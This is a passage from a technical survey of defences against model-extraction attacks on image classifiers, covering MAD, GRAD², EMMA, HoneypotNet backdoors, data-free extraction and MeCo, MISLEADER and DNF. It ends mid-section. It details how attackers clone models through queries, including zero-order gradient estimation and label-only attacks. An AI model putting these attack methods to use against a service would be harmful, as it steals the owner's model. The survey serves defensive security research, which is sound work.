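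Even so, the clone's training steps did not turn very far. In a test on CIFAR-10 where the defender knew the clone's weights, the average turn was 24.9° at reasonable values of $\varepsilon$. The cosine of that angle is about 0.91, so a step still went about 91% as far in the true direction as an unperturbed step of the same length. When the defender could replace the answer completely, the average turn rose to 114.7° with the clone's weights known, but only to 76.5° with a surrogate.

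A variant of MAD never changes the top class. Attackers defeated it by discarding the probabilities and training on the labels, which gave them clones as accurate as those of an undefended model. Discarding the probabilities was also the best countermeasure tried against ordinary MAD, but the clone remained 9 points less accurate because some labels were wrong. A later attack, *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), was designed for services that return only labels. The paper tests it against MAD on CIFAR-10 and presents it as able to evade the defence.

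### Steering the step towards a target

In 2022, *How to Steer Your Adversary* changed the goal. Its defence, GRAD², pushes the clone's step towards a direction $z$ that the defender chooses:

$$\max_{\tilde y}\;\langle G^{\top}\tilde y,\,z\rangle
\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde y\ge 0,\;\; \sum_k\tilde y_k=1,\;\; \|\tilde y-y\|_1\le\varepsilon .$$

The objective can be rewritten as $\tilde y^{\top}(Gz)$, where each entry of $Gz$ is the value to the defender of putting probability on one class. The problem is now linear, and a greedy method solves it exactly. The method moves up to $\varepsilon/2$ of probability to the most valuable class, taking it from the least valuable class first and emptying each class before starting on the next.

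Suppose the posterior is 0.7 cat, 0.2 dog and 0.1 fox, the classes' values are 0.5, 2 and −1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. The defender adds 0.2 to dog, taking the first 0.1 from fox, which falls to zero, and the other 0.1 from cat. The user receives 0.6 cat, 0.4 dog and 0 fox, and the objective rises from 0.65 to 1.1. Sorting the classes takes most of the time, so the running time grows only slightly faster than the number of classes.

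GRAD² uses the same $z$ for every query, a vector of ones, which pushes all the clone's weights upwards. This direction was chosen only because it is unhelpful to the attacker and never changes. The defender could instead point $z$ directly against the clone's true step, which would be close to what MAD does, but that step differs from query to query, so the pushes would differ too and could partly cancel out over a training run. In the paper's tests, defences coordinated like GRAD² did better than uncoordinated ones.

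When the defences lowered user accuracy by one point, clones of a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassified 16.4% of test images under GRAD² and 12.6% under MAD, compared with 9% with no defence. The attacker's queries in this test resembled users' inputs. When the queries were CIFAR-100 images, which come from 100 different classes, and user accuracy fell by five points, clones made more errors under MAD (25.9%) than under GRAD² (22.4%). On the bird photographs, the Adaptive Misinformation defence often did better than both. It gives misleading answers mainly to queries that look unlike the original model's training data, so it depends on attackers sending such queries.

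The paper also compared defences at a fixed average $\ell_1$ distance between the original and released posteriors. On CIFAR-10, with queries that resembled users' inputs, GRAD² needed large changes to the posteriors to have much effect. It raised the clone's error from 9% to only 9.5% at a distance of 0.1, and to 15.5% at 0.5. The defender also received the attacker's queries in one batch and trained its surrogate on them, an advantage that a real service might lack.

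These later comparisons also retested MAD. On the bird photographs, with users losing two points of accuracy, Orekondy and colleagues had reported that the clone lost 23. In the 2022 tests, it lost 16 points when the queries were unlike users' inputs and 12 when they were similar. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise Transition Matrix*, found a loss of about 14 points in both cases. The networks and query images differed between the studies, so these are not exact replications. MAD helped in all of them, but by less than in the original experiment.

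### What a fresh perturbation costs

MAD needs the whole matrix $G$. Computing each row takes one backward pass through the surrogate to find how every weight affects an output, so the time per query rises with the number of classes. Orekondy and colleagues measured this time on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor.

| Classifier | Classes | No defence (milliseconds) | MAD (milliseconds) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
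| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 0.9 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 1.9 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 2.2 | 69.3 |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 200 | 4.5 | 446.9 |
| Everyday objects (Caltech-256) | 256 | 4.9 | 816.0 |

With the defence, each query took about 165 times as long, a delay of 0.8 seconds. A customer who uploads one photograph may not notice this, but a company that answers millions of queries would. A smaller surrogate cut the time for Caltech-256 to 0.3 seconds, still about 60 times the undefended figure.

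GRAD² avoids this computation because its greedy method needs only the $K$ numbers in $Gz$, not $G$ itself. One backward pass gives the clone's step $G^{\top}\tilde y$. The defender takes the inner product of that step with $z$ and differentiates the result with respect to $\tilde y$, which gives $Gz$. *How to Steer Your Adversary* estimates that this method, called double backpropagation, takes as much computation as roughly three extra forward passes through the surrogate, on top of the one that computes its output. If the surrogate is as large as the original model, each query takes about five times as much computation as it would without the defence, regardless of the number of classes.

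Both defences perturb every answer, so an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts. *D-ADD* (2025) argues that always-on perturbation has to stay weak to keep the service useful, which limits its protection. It therefore combines perturbation with a detector of malicious queries, so the defence again has to recognise attackers.

### One matrix for every answer

Wu and colleagues avoid the cost at query time by learning the perturbation in advance. Their defence, EMMA, multiplies every posterior by the same matrix:

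$$\tilde y = f(x)\,T .$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original posterior written as a row, and $T$ has one row and one column per class. The entry $T_{ij}$ is the share of class $i$'s probability that moves to class $j$, so no entry is negative and each row sums to 1. For 256 classes, the multiplication takes about 65,000 products, which is negligible compared with running the network. The matrix would be less convenient for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, because it would have 2.5 billion entries.

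Such matrices come from research on learning with wrong labels, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an annotator labels an example of class $i$ as class $j$. If the original model gives class $i$ probability 1, the released answer is row $i$ of $T$. Training on that row with cross-entropy has the same average effect as training on labels drawn at random from it. Wu and colleagues prove a more general version for uncertain posteriors, in which some examples count more than others. For an attacker, training on EMMA's answers is therefore like training on a badly labelled dataset.

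Consider a matrix for three classes:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}0.40&0.35&0.25\\0.25&0.40&0.35\\0.35&0.25&0.40\end{pmatrix}.$$

The perturbation leaves 40% of each class's probability in place, moves 35% to the next class and moves 25% to the one after that. A confident posterior of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) becomes (0.387, 0.352, 0.261). The first class still leads, but by 3.5 percentage points instead of 82. A less certain posterior of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15) becomes (0.3325, 0.355, 0.3125), so the second class now leads. Users therefore lose accuracy on inputs where the original model was unsure, which may be where they most wanted help.

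The uneven off-diagonal entries cause this change. Suppose every class kept 40% and gave 30% to each of the others. Each released probability would then equal 0.3 plus one tenth of the original, so the classes would always stay in the same order. The uncertain posterior would become (0.345, 0.34, 0.315), with the first class still ahead. A uniform matrix harms users less than an uneven one. EMMA's optimisation is therefore worthwhile only if the uneven matrix hurts clones much more.

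### Learning the matrix

The defender trains $T$ against a surrogate attacker $g$ with weights $\theta$. Three losses are involved, each averaged over a set of query images. The first is the attack loss, which the surrogate minimises in order to copy the perturbed answers:

$$L_{\text{attack}}(\theta,T)=-\sum_i \big(f(x)T\big)_i\,\log g(x;\theta)_i .$$

The second, the misinformation loss, is small when the surrogate gives a low probability to $k$, the class that the original model ranked first:

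$$L_{\text{mis}}(\theta)=-\log\big(1-g(x;\theta)_k\big).$$

If the surrogate gives $k$ a probability of 0.9, this loss is about 2.3 in natural logarithms, and at 0.3 it is about 0.36. The loss never goes below zero, so the defender can't improve its score without limit by making the clone more wrong, unlike in the earlier toy example. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* had used a loss of the same form to train a network that gives wrong answers on purpose.

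The third is the alignment loss, which protects users by keeping the released probability of $k$ high:

$$L_{\text{align}}(T)=-\log\big(f(x)T\big)_k .$$

The defender minimises the combination

$$L_{\text{defence}}=\lambda\,L_{\text{align}}+(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{mis}} .$$

In this formula, the trade-off weight $\lambda$ multiplies the users' term, so a larger $\lambda$ gives less protection against copying, whereas in the weighted sums of the earlier sections a larger $\lambda$ gave more protection.

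If the surrogate copied every answer perfectly, the released probability of $k$ and the surrogate's probability of $k$ would be the same number, $p$. The defender would minimise $-\lambda\log p-(1-\lambda)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=\lambda$. Against such an attacker, the defence could only lower the confidence of its answers towards $\lambda$. The clone's answers would be as good as those the users receive, so EMMA depends on clones learning imperfectly or from unfamiliar images.

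The training loop repeats four steps on small batches of query images.

1. **Virtual step.** Calculate where one training step would take the surrogate under the current matrix: $\tilde\theta(T)=\theta-a\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{attack}}(\theta,T)$, where $a$ is the step size. The surrogate doesn't actually move yet.
2. **Update of the matrix.** Change $T$ in the direction that reduces the defence loss, with $L_{\text{mis}}$ evaluated at $\tilde\theta(T)$. The misinformation loss doesn't contain $T$, so the virtual step is its only link to the matrix.
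3. **Clipping and normalising.** The update may leave negative entries or rows that don't sum to 1. Set the negative entries to zero and divide each row by its sum. A row of (0.9, 0.3, −0.1) becomes (0.9, 0.3, 0) and then (0.75, 0.25, 0).
4. **Real step.** Train the surrogate for one step on answers perturbed by the new matrix.

The loop ends when the matrix has almost stopped changing. The defender then discards the surrogate and uses $T$ in the live service.

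### How much the matrix protects

Wu and colleagues compared EMMA with earlier defences on three image classifiers. For each classifier, they tried one set of queries unlike users' inputs and one set of ImageNet photographs chosen to resemble those inputs. The table gives the clone's accuracy when each defence lowers the classifier's accuracy for users by one percentage point.

| Original model | Attacker's queries | No defence | MAD | GRAD² | EMMA |
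|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 images | 85.17% | 80.57% | 77.42% | 61.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Similar to users' inputs | 91.78% | 88.67% | 87.29% | 84.10% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 images | 51.95% | 36.56% | 41.21% | 28.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | Similar to users' inputs | 66.82% | 58.74% | 58.39% | 56.73% |
| Bird species | Caltech-256 images | 48.93% | 37.16% | 35.69% | 19.10% |
| Bird species | Similar to users' inputs | 62.12% | 50.98% | 50.27% | 36.35% |

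EMMA produced the least accurate clone in every row. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the clone's accuracy by 23 points when the queries were unfamiliar but by fewer than 8 when they resembled users' inputs. This fits Mori and colleagues' theorem on shared inputs. Uncertain answers probably contribute too. A model trained on ten classes will often give uncertain answers for images from a hundred others, and those are the answers whose top class the matrix can change. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a company whose attackers can collect realistic photographs.

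Giving up more user accuracy didn't close the gap. With similar queries and a five-point loss in user accuracy, the CIFAR-10 clone was still 77.52% accurate. Adaptive Misinformation did slightly better, limiting the clone to 76.72%. The defender trained the matrix on the attacker's query set in these experiments, but EMMA kept much of its effect in a test where the matrix was trained on a different set.

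A separate comparison tested whether optimising the matrix was worthwhile. Wu and colleagues built a uniform matrix with the same overall amount of noise as the optimised one. For CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 queries, the clone was 32.41% accurate with the optimised matrix and 71.43% with the uniform one. Users were also worse off with the optimised matrix, at 93.87% accuracy against 94.81%, so roughly one point of the users' accuracy went towards that 39-point difference. (Users lost about half a point even with the uniform matrix, so it was probably not as perfectly even as the example above.)

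The clone's accuracy of 32.41% is hard to reconcile with the main results. The original model was 95.33% accurate, so the optimised matrix lowered accuracy for users by 1.46 points. In the main comparison, the clone was 61.79% accurate when users lost one point and 52.91% when they lost two, which suggests a figure in the fifties for a loss of 1.46. The reported spread between runs was wide, at 7.54 points, but not enough to explain the difference. The optimised matrix also did better on the other two classifiers, by 20 points on CIFAR-100 and 12 on the bird photographs, with a smaller extra loss of accuracy for users. Optimisation probably helps, but the CIFAR-10 result may overstate how much.

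The main comparison is also limited because it holds constant the users' loss of accuracy but not the change in the probabilities they receive, which EMMA alters a great deal. For CIFAR-10 with similar queries, one learned matrix lowered users' accuracy by only 2.35 points but had a noise rate of 77%. A class that the original model was certain about would come back with a probability of about 0.23 on average, an $\ell_1$ distance of roughly 1.5 out of a possible 2. *How to Steer Your Adversary* left defences out of its accuracy comparisons when this distance exceeded 1, on the grounds that a defender can preserve accuracy while destroying the information in the probabilities. That rule would have excluded this matrix. Its output would still suit customers who need only a label, but a company could serve them by returning the label without any probabilities.

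Using the same matrix $T$ for every query is also a security weakness, because an attacker who learned $T$ could usually invert it and recover the original posteriors.

### A last layer that marks the clone

In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) accept that the attacker will get a working clone, but they try to plant a backdoor in it. A backdoor is a hidden response to a particular signal, called the trigger, which here is a small square of pixels near the corner of an image. The clone classifies ordinary images normally, but when the square is present, it tends to choose a class the defender picked in advance. The defender can use this to show that a rival's model is a copy, or to make the copy fail.

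Planting the backdoor is difficult because the attacker trains only on its own images, none of which contain the trigger. The defence exploits a weakness found in many neural networks. A single pattern can push almost any image towards a chosen class, even though nobody trained the network to respond to it. The defender adjusts its answers to ordinary images so that a model trained on those answers will share a weakness to the defender's pattern.

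To do this, the defender keeps the original network but replaces its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class probabilities. If $H$ is the released model with the new layer, $f$ the original model and $\delta$ the trigger, the new layer minimises

$$\underbrace{L\big(H(x),f(x)\big)}_{\text{normal answers}}+\underbrace{L\big(H(x+\delta),\text{target class}\big)}_{\text{response to the trigger}},$$

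where $L$ is cross-entropy. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Train a surrogate attacker on the released model's answers.
2. Adjust the trigger so that it pushes the surrogate towards the target class more reliably.
3. Adjust the new layer to reduce the two losses above, keeping the trigger fixed.

The paper describes this as bi-level optimisation because the trigger depends on the surrogate, which depends on the released answers. Unlike in EMMA, however, the update in the third step doesn't calculate how a change in the answers would alter the surrogate. The defender instead accounts for the attacker's reply by simulating it again in the next round. Only the last layer changes, so the company doesn't need to retrain the original model or have its training data, and answering a query takes no extra computation.

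The experiments gave the defender less information than those for GRAD² and EMMA. The defender trained the surrogate on 5,000 images from one public collection, while the attacker sent 30,000 queries from another. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested five attacks on four classifiers. When the trigger was added, the clones assigned between 56.99% and 92.35% of images to the target class. Clones of undefended models did so for at most about 12.5% of images. That maximum was on CIFAR-10, where a tenth of the images already belong to the target class. With other clone architectures, the success rate was at least 51.68%. The backdoor also worked in clones trained only on labels, with success rates of at least 78%.

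To prove ownership, the defender adds the trigger to images from the other classes and measures the share that the suspect model assigns to the target class. The HoneypotNet paper suggests 10% as a possible threshold. Clones of the defended models scored above 52%, and clones of undefended models scored no more than 2%. One published detector failed to identify images carrying the trigger, and one backdoor-removal method left the backdoor largely intact, though neither was designed to counter HoneypotNet.

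The clones worked almost as well as before. With KnockoffNets on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 82.96% to 82.28%, and no test showed a drop of five points or more. An attacker who keeps a clone private would therefore lose little. The backdoor is more useful against a competitor that sells access to its clone, because the defender can then send it images with the trigger.

The released model also responds to the trigger, because the second term of the loss trains it to. The paper argues that the defence adds no security risk to the original model because the backdoor is confined to the new layer. But customers use the model with that layer attached. Someone who discovered the trigger, perhaps by searching for it in their own clone, could try it on the company's live service.

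## Attackers who generate their own queries: three levels

EMMA and HoneypotNet are both designed to defend against an attacker who sends existing images. Wang, Gu and colleagues designed HoneypotNet specifically for attackers who select their queries from real data. But an attacker who wants to copy a classifier of rare medical scans, for example, may have no suitable images. That attacker can train a generator to create them, which adds the third level to the defender's problem.

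### Copying a model without any data

The choice of query images matters more when the classifier's task is harder. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues copied a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 95.5% accurate. The clone reached 93.5% with CIFAR-100 images as queries, at most 66.6% with photographs of house numbers, and 37.2% with handwritten digits. A classifier of house numbers was much easier to copy, and even queries of random noise produced a clone that was over 84% accurate. Noise fails on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10. In *MAZE* (2020), a CIFAR-10 clone trained on noise had 0.11 times the original's accuracy, about what guessing would achieve with ten classes.

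Data-free extraction replaces the noise with images from a generator, a network $G_v$ with weights $v$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$ into an image. If $f$ is the original model and $h_w$ the clone, Truong and colleagues train both of the attacker's networks on one quantity:

$$\min_{w}\;\max_{v}\;\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\ell\big(f(G_v(z)),\,h_w(G_v(z))\big)\Big].$$

The clone is trained to match the original's answers on the generated images, while the generator is trained to produce images on which the two models disagree. Once the clone classifies images of ordinary cats correctly, more of them would teach it little, so it learns more from images that the two models still classify differently.

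The attack alternates between two kinds of step:

1. **Generator step.** Generate a batch of images, estimate how to change them so that the disagreement grows, and adjust the generator in that direction.
2. **Clone steps.** Generate five new batches, collect the original model's answers, and train the clone on them.

The clone steps are ordinary training. The generator step is harder because the attacker can't see the original model's weights, so it can't calculate how a change to an image would change the answer. It sends the image $x$ and a copy moved a tiny distance $\delta$ in a random direction $u$, then estimates the slope of the disagreement $L$ from the two answers:

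$$\text{slope}\approx\frac{L(x+\delta u)-L(x)}{\delta}.$$

One random direction per image was enough. Ten directions give a better estimate but take eleven queries instead of two, which cuts the share of the query budget left for training the clone from 71% to 31%. To reach 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the attack needed about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. The estimate can be very rough as long as it has the right sign. When Truong and colleagues reversed the sign at random half the time, the clone never got above 20% accuracy.

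With 20 million queries, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 88.1% accuracy. The house-number clone reached 95.2% with 2 million, compared with 96.2% for the original. At the $0.50 per thousand queries that Google charged in 2016, the CIFAR-10 attack would cost $10,000. Neither query count includes the trial runs an attacker would need to find good training settings. An attacker who can get images as suitable as CIFAR-100 does better without a generator. The third level therefore matters most for models whose inputs are hard to find, though Truong and colleagues point out that these models are often the most valuable.

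The attack's success also depends on the loss. With KL divergence, the CIFAR-10 clone reached only 76.7%, probably because the gradients of that loss shrink as the clone improves, leaving little to train the generator with. Comparing logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, works better. The logarithm of each probability equals its logit minus a constant that is the same for every class. Because the original model's logits average almost zero, the attacker can closely approximate them by subtracting the mean log-probability from each log-probability.

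Taking logarithms magnifies small changes in tiny probabilities. If a defender raises a probability from 0.0001 to 0.001, its natural logarithm rises by 2.3, but few users would notice the difference. A defence can therefore disrupt this attack considerably while barely affecting users, at least as long as the attacker relies on the probabilities.

*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022) presents an attack, DFMS-HL, that needs only labels from the released model. It trains the generator with the clone's gradients in place of the released model's. The attacker knows the clone's weights and can calculate its gradients exactly, so the attack needs fewer queries.

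### Adding noise to the query

The attacker estimates the slope by dividing a tiny difference by a tiny step, so a small error in the difference can change the estimate greatly. *Defending against Data-Free Model Extraction by Distributionally Robust Defensive Training* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces MeCo, a defence that exploits this. A small network adds a random, query-dependent perturbation to each query before it reaches the classifier. Suppose moving an image by 0.001 would raise the disagreement by 0.002, a slope of 2. If the random perturbations shift that difference by 0.01 in either direction, the attacker measures a slope of 12 or −8. With a slope of −8, it adjusts the generator in the wrong direction.

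The perturbation must not spoil the answers that users get, and the defender doesn't know exactly which inputs users will send. MeCo handles this with distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst case among all distributions close to a known one. Let $g_\theta$ be the classifier, $q_\omega(x,\xi)$ the perturbation for input $x$ and random noise $\xi$, and $\mu_0$ the distribution of the training data. The defender solves

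$$\min_{\theta,\omega}\;\max_{\mu:\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\|\mu_0)\le\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mu}\Big[\ell\big(g_\theta(x+q_\omega(x,\xi)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

subject to

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu}\big\|g_\theta(x+q_\omega(x,\xi))-g_\theta(x)\big\|_1\le\tau .$$

The maximisation finds the inputs, within a distance $\beta$ of the training data, on which the perturbed classifier does worst. The side condition keeps the posteriors close to their unperturbed values. In practice, a penalty replaces the side condition, and the training loop moves each batch of training images a few small steps towards higher loss, with an extra force that stops them from bunching together. The loop then adds the perturbation and updates both networks.

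The inner player in MeCo represents difficult users, so MeCo is a min-max problem with no simulated attacker. Its objective also doesn't reward errors in a clone. A perturbation network that always returned zero would satisfy the side condition without protecting the model. MeCo relies on training to leave some perturbation in place, and on that perturbation being small for familiar images and large for unfamiliar ones.

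Measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The defence moved the posteriors for ordinary test images by an average $\ell_1$ distance of only 0.099, while reducing the accuracy of clones from the attack by Truong and colleagues from 87.36% to 51.68%. Wang, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the defence weakens when queries resemble the training data, because those queries get smaller perturbations.

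They also tested an attacker who knew about MeCo and added a learned random perturbation of its own. Its clone was only 25.79% accurate, which is worse than the standard attack achieved without the addition. A more natural response would be to send each image several times and average the answers. That would multiply the number of queries, and a defender could block it by always giving a repeated image the same perturbation.

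### The defender's three problems

A defender who does simulate the attacker has to include the generator. In the two-level problem, the attacker's queries follow a fixed distribution $P$. With a generator, the distribution changes whenever the released model or the clone changes. Writing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,w,v)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\ell\big(g_\theta(G_v(z)),\,h_w(G_v(z))\big)\Big]$$

for the disagreement between the released model and the clone on generated images, the defender's problem becomes

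$$\min_\theta\;F\big(\theta,w^*(\theta)\big)$$

subject to

$$w^*(\theta)\in\arg\min_w\;\mathcal{L}\big(\theta,w,v^*(\theta,w)\big),\qquad v^*(\theta,w)\in\arg\max_v\;\mathcal{L}(\theta,w,v).$$

At the top level, the defender chooses which model to release. At the middle level, the attacker trains a clone of that model, and at the bottom level, the attacker trains a generator to produce the queries that are hardest for that clone.

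Suppose the defender distorts the answers to blurred images only. A simulated attacker with a fixed set of sharp photographs would never encounter the distortion, so the defence would appear useless. A generator would start producing blurred images as soon as the clone got them wrong. The attacker might then waste many of its queries on them, or it might quickly learn the distortion and move on to other images. The defender can find out which only by simulating how the generator responds to the distortion.

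### MISLEADER's two shortcuts

Cheng and colleagues write down this kind of problem for MISLEADER, the defence they propose for attackers whose queries may look like anyone else's. Their general objective has two levels and the same form as the weighted sum introduced earlier, with the trade-off weight $\lambda$ multiplying the clone's term:

$$\min_\theta\;\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,g_\theta)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,h_{w^*(\theta)})\big].$$

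The first term keeps the model accurate for users, and the second penalises agreement between the clone and the original. In the version for attackers who have data, the clone $h_{w^*(\theta)}$ trains on the released model's answers to that data. The data-free version adds the generator, which brings the number of levels to three.

MISLEADER doesn't optimise this objective directly. One shortcut is to compare the clone with the released model instead of the original:

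$$\min_\theta\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f,g_\theta)\big]-\lambda\,\min_w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(g_\theta,h_w)\big]\Big\}.$$

This makes the game zero-sum, so the defender can train both sides in turn without calculating how each change to the released model would affect the clone.

The drawback is that the objective can reward the wrong outcome. Suppose the original answers 0 to some input and the released model answers 1. A clone that learns to answer 1 has been misled, but the defender gets no credit because the clone agrees with the released model. A clone that fails to learn the distortion and answers 0 matches the original, yet the defender gets full credit because the clone disagrees with the released model. Something similar happened in one of Xian and colleagues' sine-wave examples, where the clone ended up closer to the original than the released answers were. MISLEADER's objective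 therefore favours answers that are hard to learn over answers that teach something false.

The other shortcut removes the generator. MISLEADER replaces it with augmented training images, which are copies of the defender's own data, typically cropped, flipped or recoloured. This leaves two levels, and the queries no longer change in response to the clone.

Using altered photographs instead of a generator also takes much less computation and avoids the instability of training a third network. But altered photographs of cats still look like cats, while a generator trained to find disagreement between the released model and the clone may produce unrecognisable images. The defender never sees how the two models behave on those images, or how a generator moves from inputs where the defence works to inputs where it doesn't. The simulated attacker is therefore closer to one who owns realistic photographs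 than to the data-free attacker in the three-level formulation.

### Training an ensemble

With both shortcuts in place, the training loop resembles the two-player loops described earlier.

1. Take a batch of training images and make augmented copies to serve as the attacker's queries.
2. Train the surrogate attacker to match the released model's answers to those copies.
3. Update the released model so that its answers stay close to the original's while its disagreement with the surrogate grows.

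The surrogate attacker's loss is KL divergence, which gave Truong and colleagues their weaker attack. This loss may weaken the attacker less here, because they attributed the weakness mainly to the training of the generator, and MISLEADER's loop has no generator.

Cheng and colleagues train three released models in this way, each distilled from the original but with a different network architecture, and combine their answers. The variety is meant to make the defence more robust. It also helps users, because two models can outvote a third that is wrong. But combining the answers could weaken the defence if the models distort an answer in different directions, because the distortions may partly cancel. Each query also has to pass through three networks.

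### What the clones could still learn

The table compares MISLEADER with earlier defences on CIFAR-10. The middle columns give the accuracy of clones from data-free attacks that use posteriors in one case and only labels (with DFMS-HL) in the other. The MISLEADER figures come from Cheng and colleagues, and the rest from Wang, Shen and colleagues.

| Defence | Clone trained on posteriors | Clone trained on labels | User accuracy |
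|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 87.36% | 84.67% | 94.91% |
| MAD | 78.06% | 84.06% | 94.58% |
| GRAD² | 79.33% | 84.28% | 94.65% |
| MeCo | 51.68% | 76.86% | 94.17% |
| MISLEADER | 40.70% | 71.04% | 95.46% |

MISLEADER lowered the clone's accuracy by almost 47 percentage points when the attacker used posteriors, but by less than 14 when the attacker used labels. The smaller number is the better measure of protection, because anyone who receives a posterior can take the most likely class from it and run the label-only attack. That attack also used fewer queries in the MeCo experiments, 8 million instead of 20 million. An attacker who receives posteriors can therefore build a clone that is 71.04% accurate by using only the labels, compared with 40.70% by using the full posteriors.

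MeCo has the same gap, probably because DFMS-HL doesn't estimate slopes from pairs of nearby answers, which MeCo's noise would distort. The noise helps only when it changes the label. MAD and GRAD² hardly affected the label-only attack, even though they could change posteriors by an $\ell_1$ distance of 1.0.

MISLEADER's gain of about half a point in user accuracy comes from comparing an ensemble of three models with a single model. Ensembles usually beat single models even without a defence, so the gain doesn't show that the defence doesn't reduce accuracy for users. An ensemble of three undefended models distilled from the same original would be a fairer baseline. If it scored above 95.46%, the difference would be the accuracy lost to the defence.

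The undefended clone accuracies that Cheng and colleagues report match those in the MeCo paper to two decimal places, so they probably reused the earlier results instead of training new clones. This is common practice, but the defended and undefended attacks may have differed in small details of training, to which data-free attacks can be sensitive. In the original attack paper, for example, Truong and colleagues could not reproduce the much better results published for the *MAZE* attack from its description, and their best attempt on CIFAR-10 reached only 45.6%.

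In some of the CIFAR-100 tests, a rival to MISLEADER called DNF left the attacker with a less accurate clone. DNF (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Neural Fortresses*) adds several exits to a network, each with a small classifier. An image leaves at the first exit whose classifier is confident enough about it. Training makes the early exits confident on unusual images and uncertain on ordinary ones, and does the reverse at the last exit. Ordinary images therefore go through the whole network, while unusual ones leave early with an answer based on crude features. The exits add only 0.47% to the number of trainable weights, and a query that leaves early takes less computation to answer, whereas MISLEADER runs three networks for every query.

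### Does it work when queries look ordinary?

DNF's training treats unusual images differently from ordinary ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues say MISLEADER doesn't need attackers' queries to be unusual. Their claim seems to conflict with Mori and colleagues' theorem that a capable attacker who sends the same kind of inputs as users gets a copy as good as the answers users receive. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) makes the same point as the theorem informally, calling theft "generally inevitable" when the attacker's queries are close enough to users' inputs and the budget is large enough.

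As with EMMA, any protection from MISLEADER's objective has to come from clones that learn imperfectly. If the clone can reproduce any released model exactly, $\min_w \mathbb{E}[\ell(g_\theta,h_w)]$ is zero whatever the defender does, and only the users' term is left. The best choice is then $g_\theta=f$, so the defender releases the original model unchanged.

The claim is correct in the narrower sense that MISLEADER doesn't have to detect unusual queries or answer them by a separate rule, so an attacker has no detector to evade. This is a practical advantage because an attacker can now start from a ready-made image generator whose first queries already look like photographs. But the results in the table come from data-free attacks, so they don't show how well the defence would work against an attacker with plenty of realistic images.

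Cheng and colleagues also prove two theorems that bound errors arising in their method. Neither guarantees that a clone fails. Such a guarantee would need a minimum error that holds for every clone an attacker could train, and Mori and colleagues' theorem rules out any useful minimum when its conditions hold. A bound could still be useful if it showed how many queries a clone needs to reach a given accuracy.

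### Keeping the generator in the problem

A literature search found no extraction defence that solves all three levels without removing one or fixing it in advance. Several come close in some respect. HoneypotNet alternates between three steps, but its third variable is the defender's own trigger. DNF uses a generator of unusual images, but the generator is trained beforehand and doesn't respond to the defence.

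*Model-Guardian* (2025) goes further and simulates a data-free attack on the model it protects. It then trains a detector of synthetic queries on images from the resulting generator and two other image generators. Across five data-free attacks, the defence reduced the clones' accuracy from between 45.60% and 94.02% to between 11.27% and 14.93%. The generator is trained once, however, and an attacker's generator could later learn to produce images that the detector misses. *Training a Secure Model Against Data-Free Model Extraction* calls its defence "attack-aware", a term that would also fit a defence trained against fixed simulated queries.

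One theoretical reason for the gap is that even finding a feasible solution to a three-level problem is NP-hard, as *First-order Constrained Trilevel Optimization Over Distributed Networks for Robust Coreset Selection* (2026) notes. This means no known method can find one quickly in every case. For the defender, a feasible solution is a released model together with a clone and a generator that are both best replies to it. The result concerns the worst case, and researchers have still developed approximate methods for three-level problems. The same paper proposes one for choosing training data, and Giovannelli and colleagues propose another for general use.

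The amount of computation is a more immediate obstacle. The CIFAR-10 attack by Truong and colleagues used 20 million queries. A defender who reran it from scratch after each of 1,000 updates to the released model would need 20 billion. Continuing from the previous clone and generator after each update would take far less computation, but those networks might lag behind the released model, so the defender would be training against a weaker attacker than the real one.

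## Choosing the surrogate attacker

A surrogate attacker can be too weak because it lags behind the released model, its network is too small, or its training is too short. It can also be too strong, or so specific that the defence works only against that attacker. The defender has to choose the surrogate's architecture, starting weights, queries and training length, and decide whether to simulate more than one attacker.

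### Four sets of assumptions

Mori and colleagues assume the most knowledge of the attacker. In their neural-network version, the defender knows the clone's architecture, its loss and initial weights, the attacker's queries, which queries go into each batch, and the learning rate at every step. The defender can therefore replay the attacker's training exactly. They acknowledge that earlier work assumed less, but consider the assumption hard to avoid in this setting and useful for finding the limits of defence. Even with this knowledge, their defence did little when the attacker sent the same digits as users, so a better surrogate would probably not have helped there.

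The table compares these assumptions with those of three defences from the previous sections. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| | BODAME | GRAD² | EMMA | MISLEADER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The attacker's own | Chosen by the defender | Chosen by the defender | Same as the released model |
| Starting weights | The attacker's own | Distilled from the original model for 10 epochs | Distilled from the original model, stopped early | Carried over from the previous update |
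| Queries | The attacker's own, batch by batch | The attacker's full set | The attacker's full set | Altered copies of the defender's training images |
| Training during the defence | The attacker's whole run | None | One step per update of the matrix | A set number of steps per update of the released model |

### Architecture

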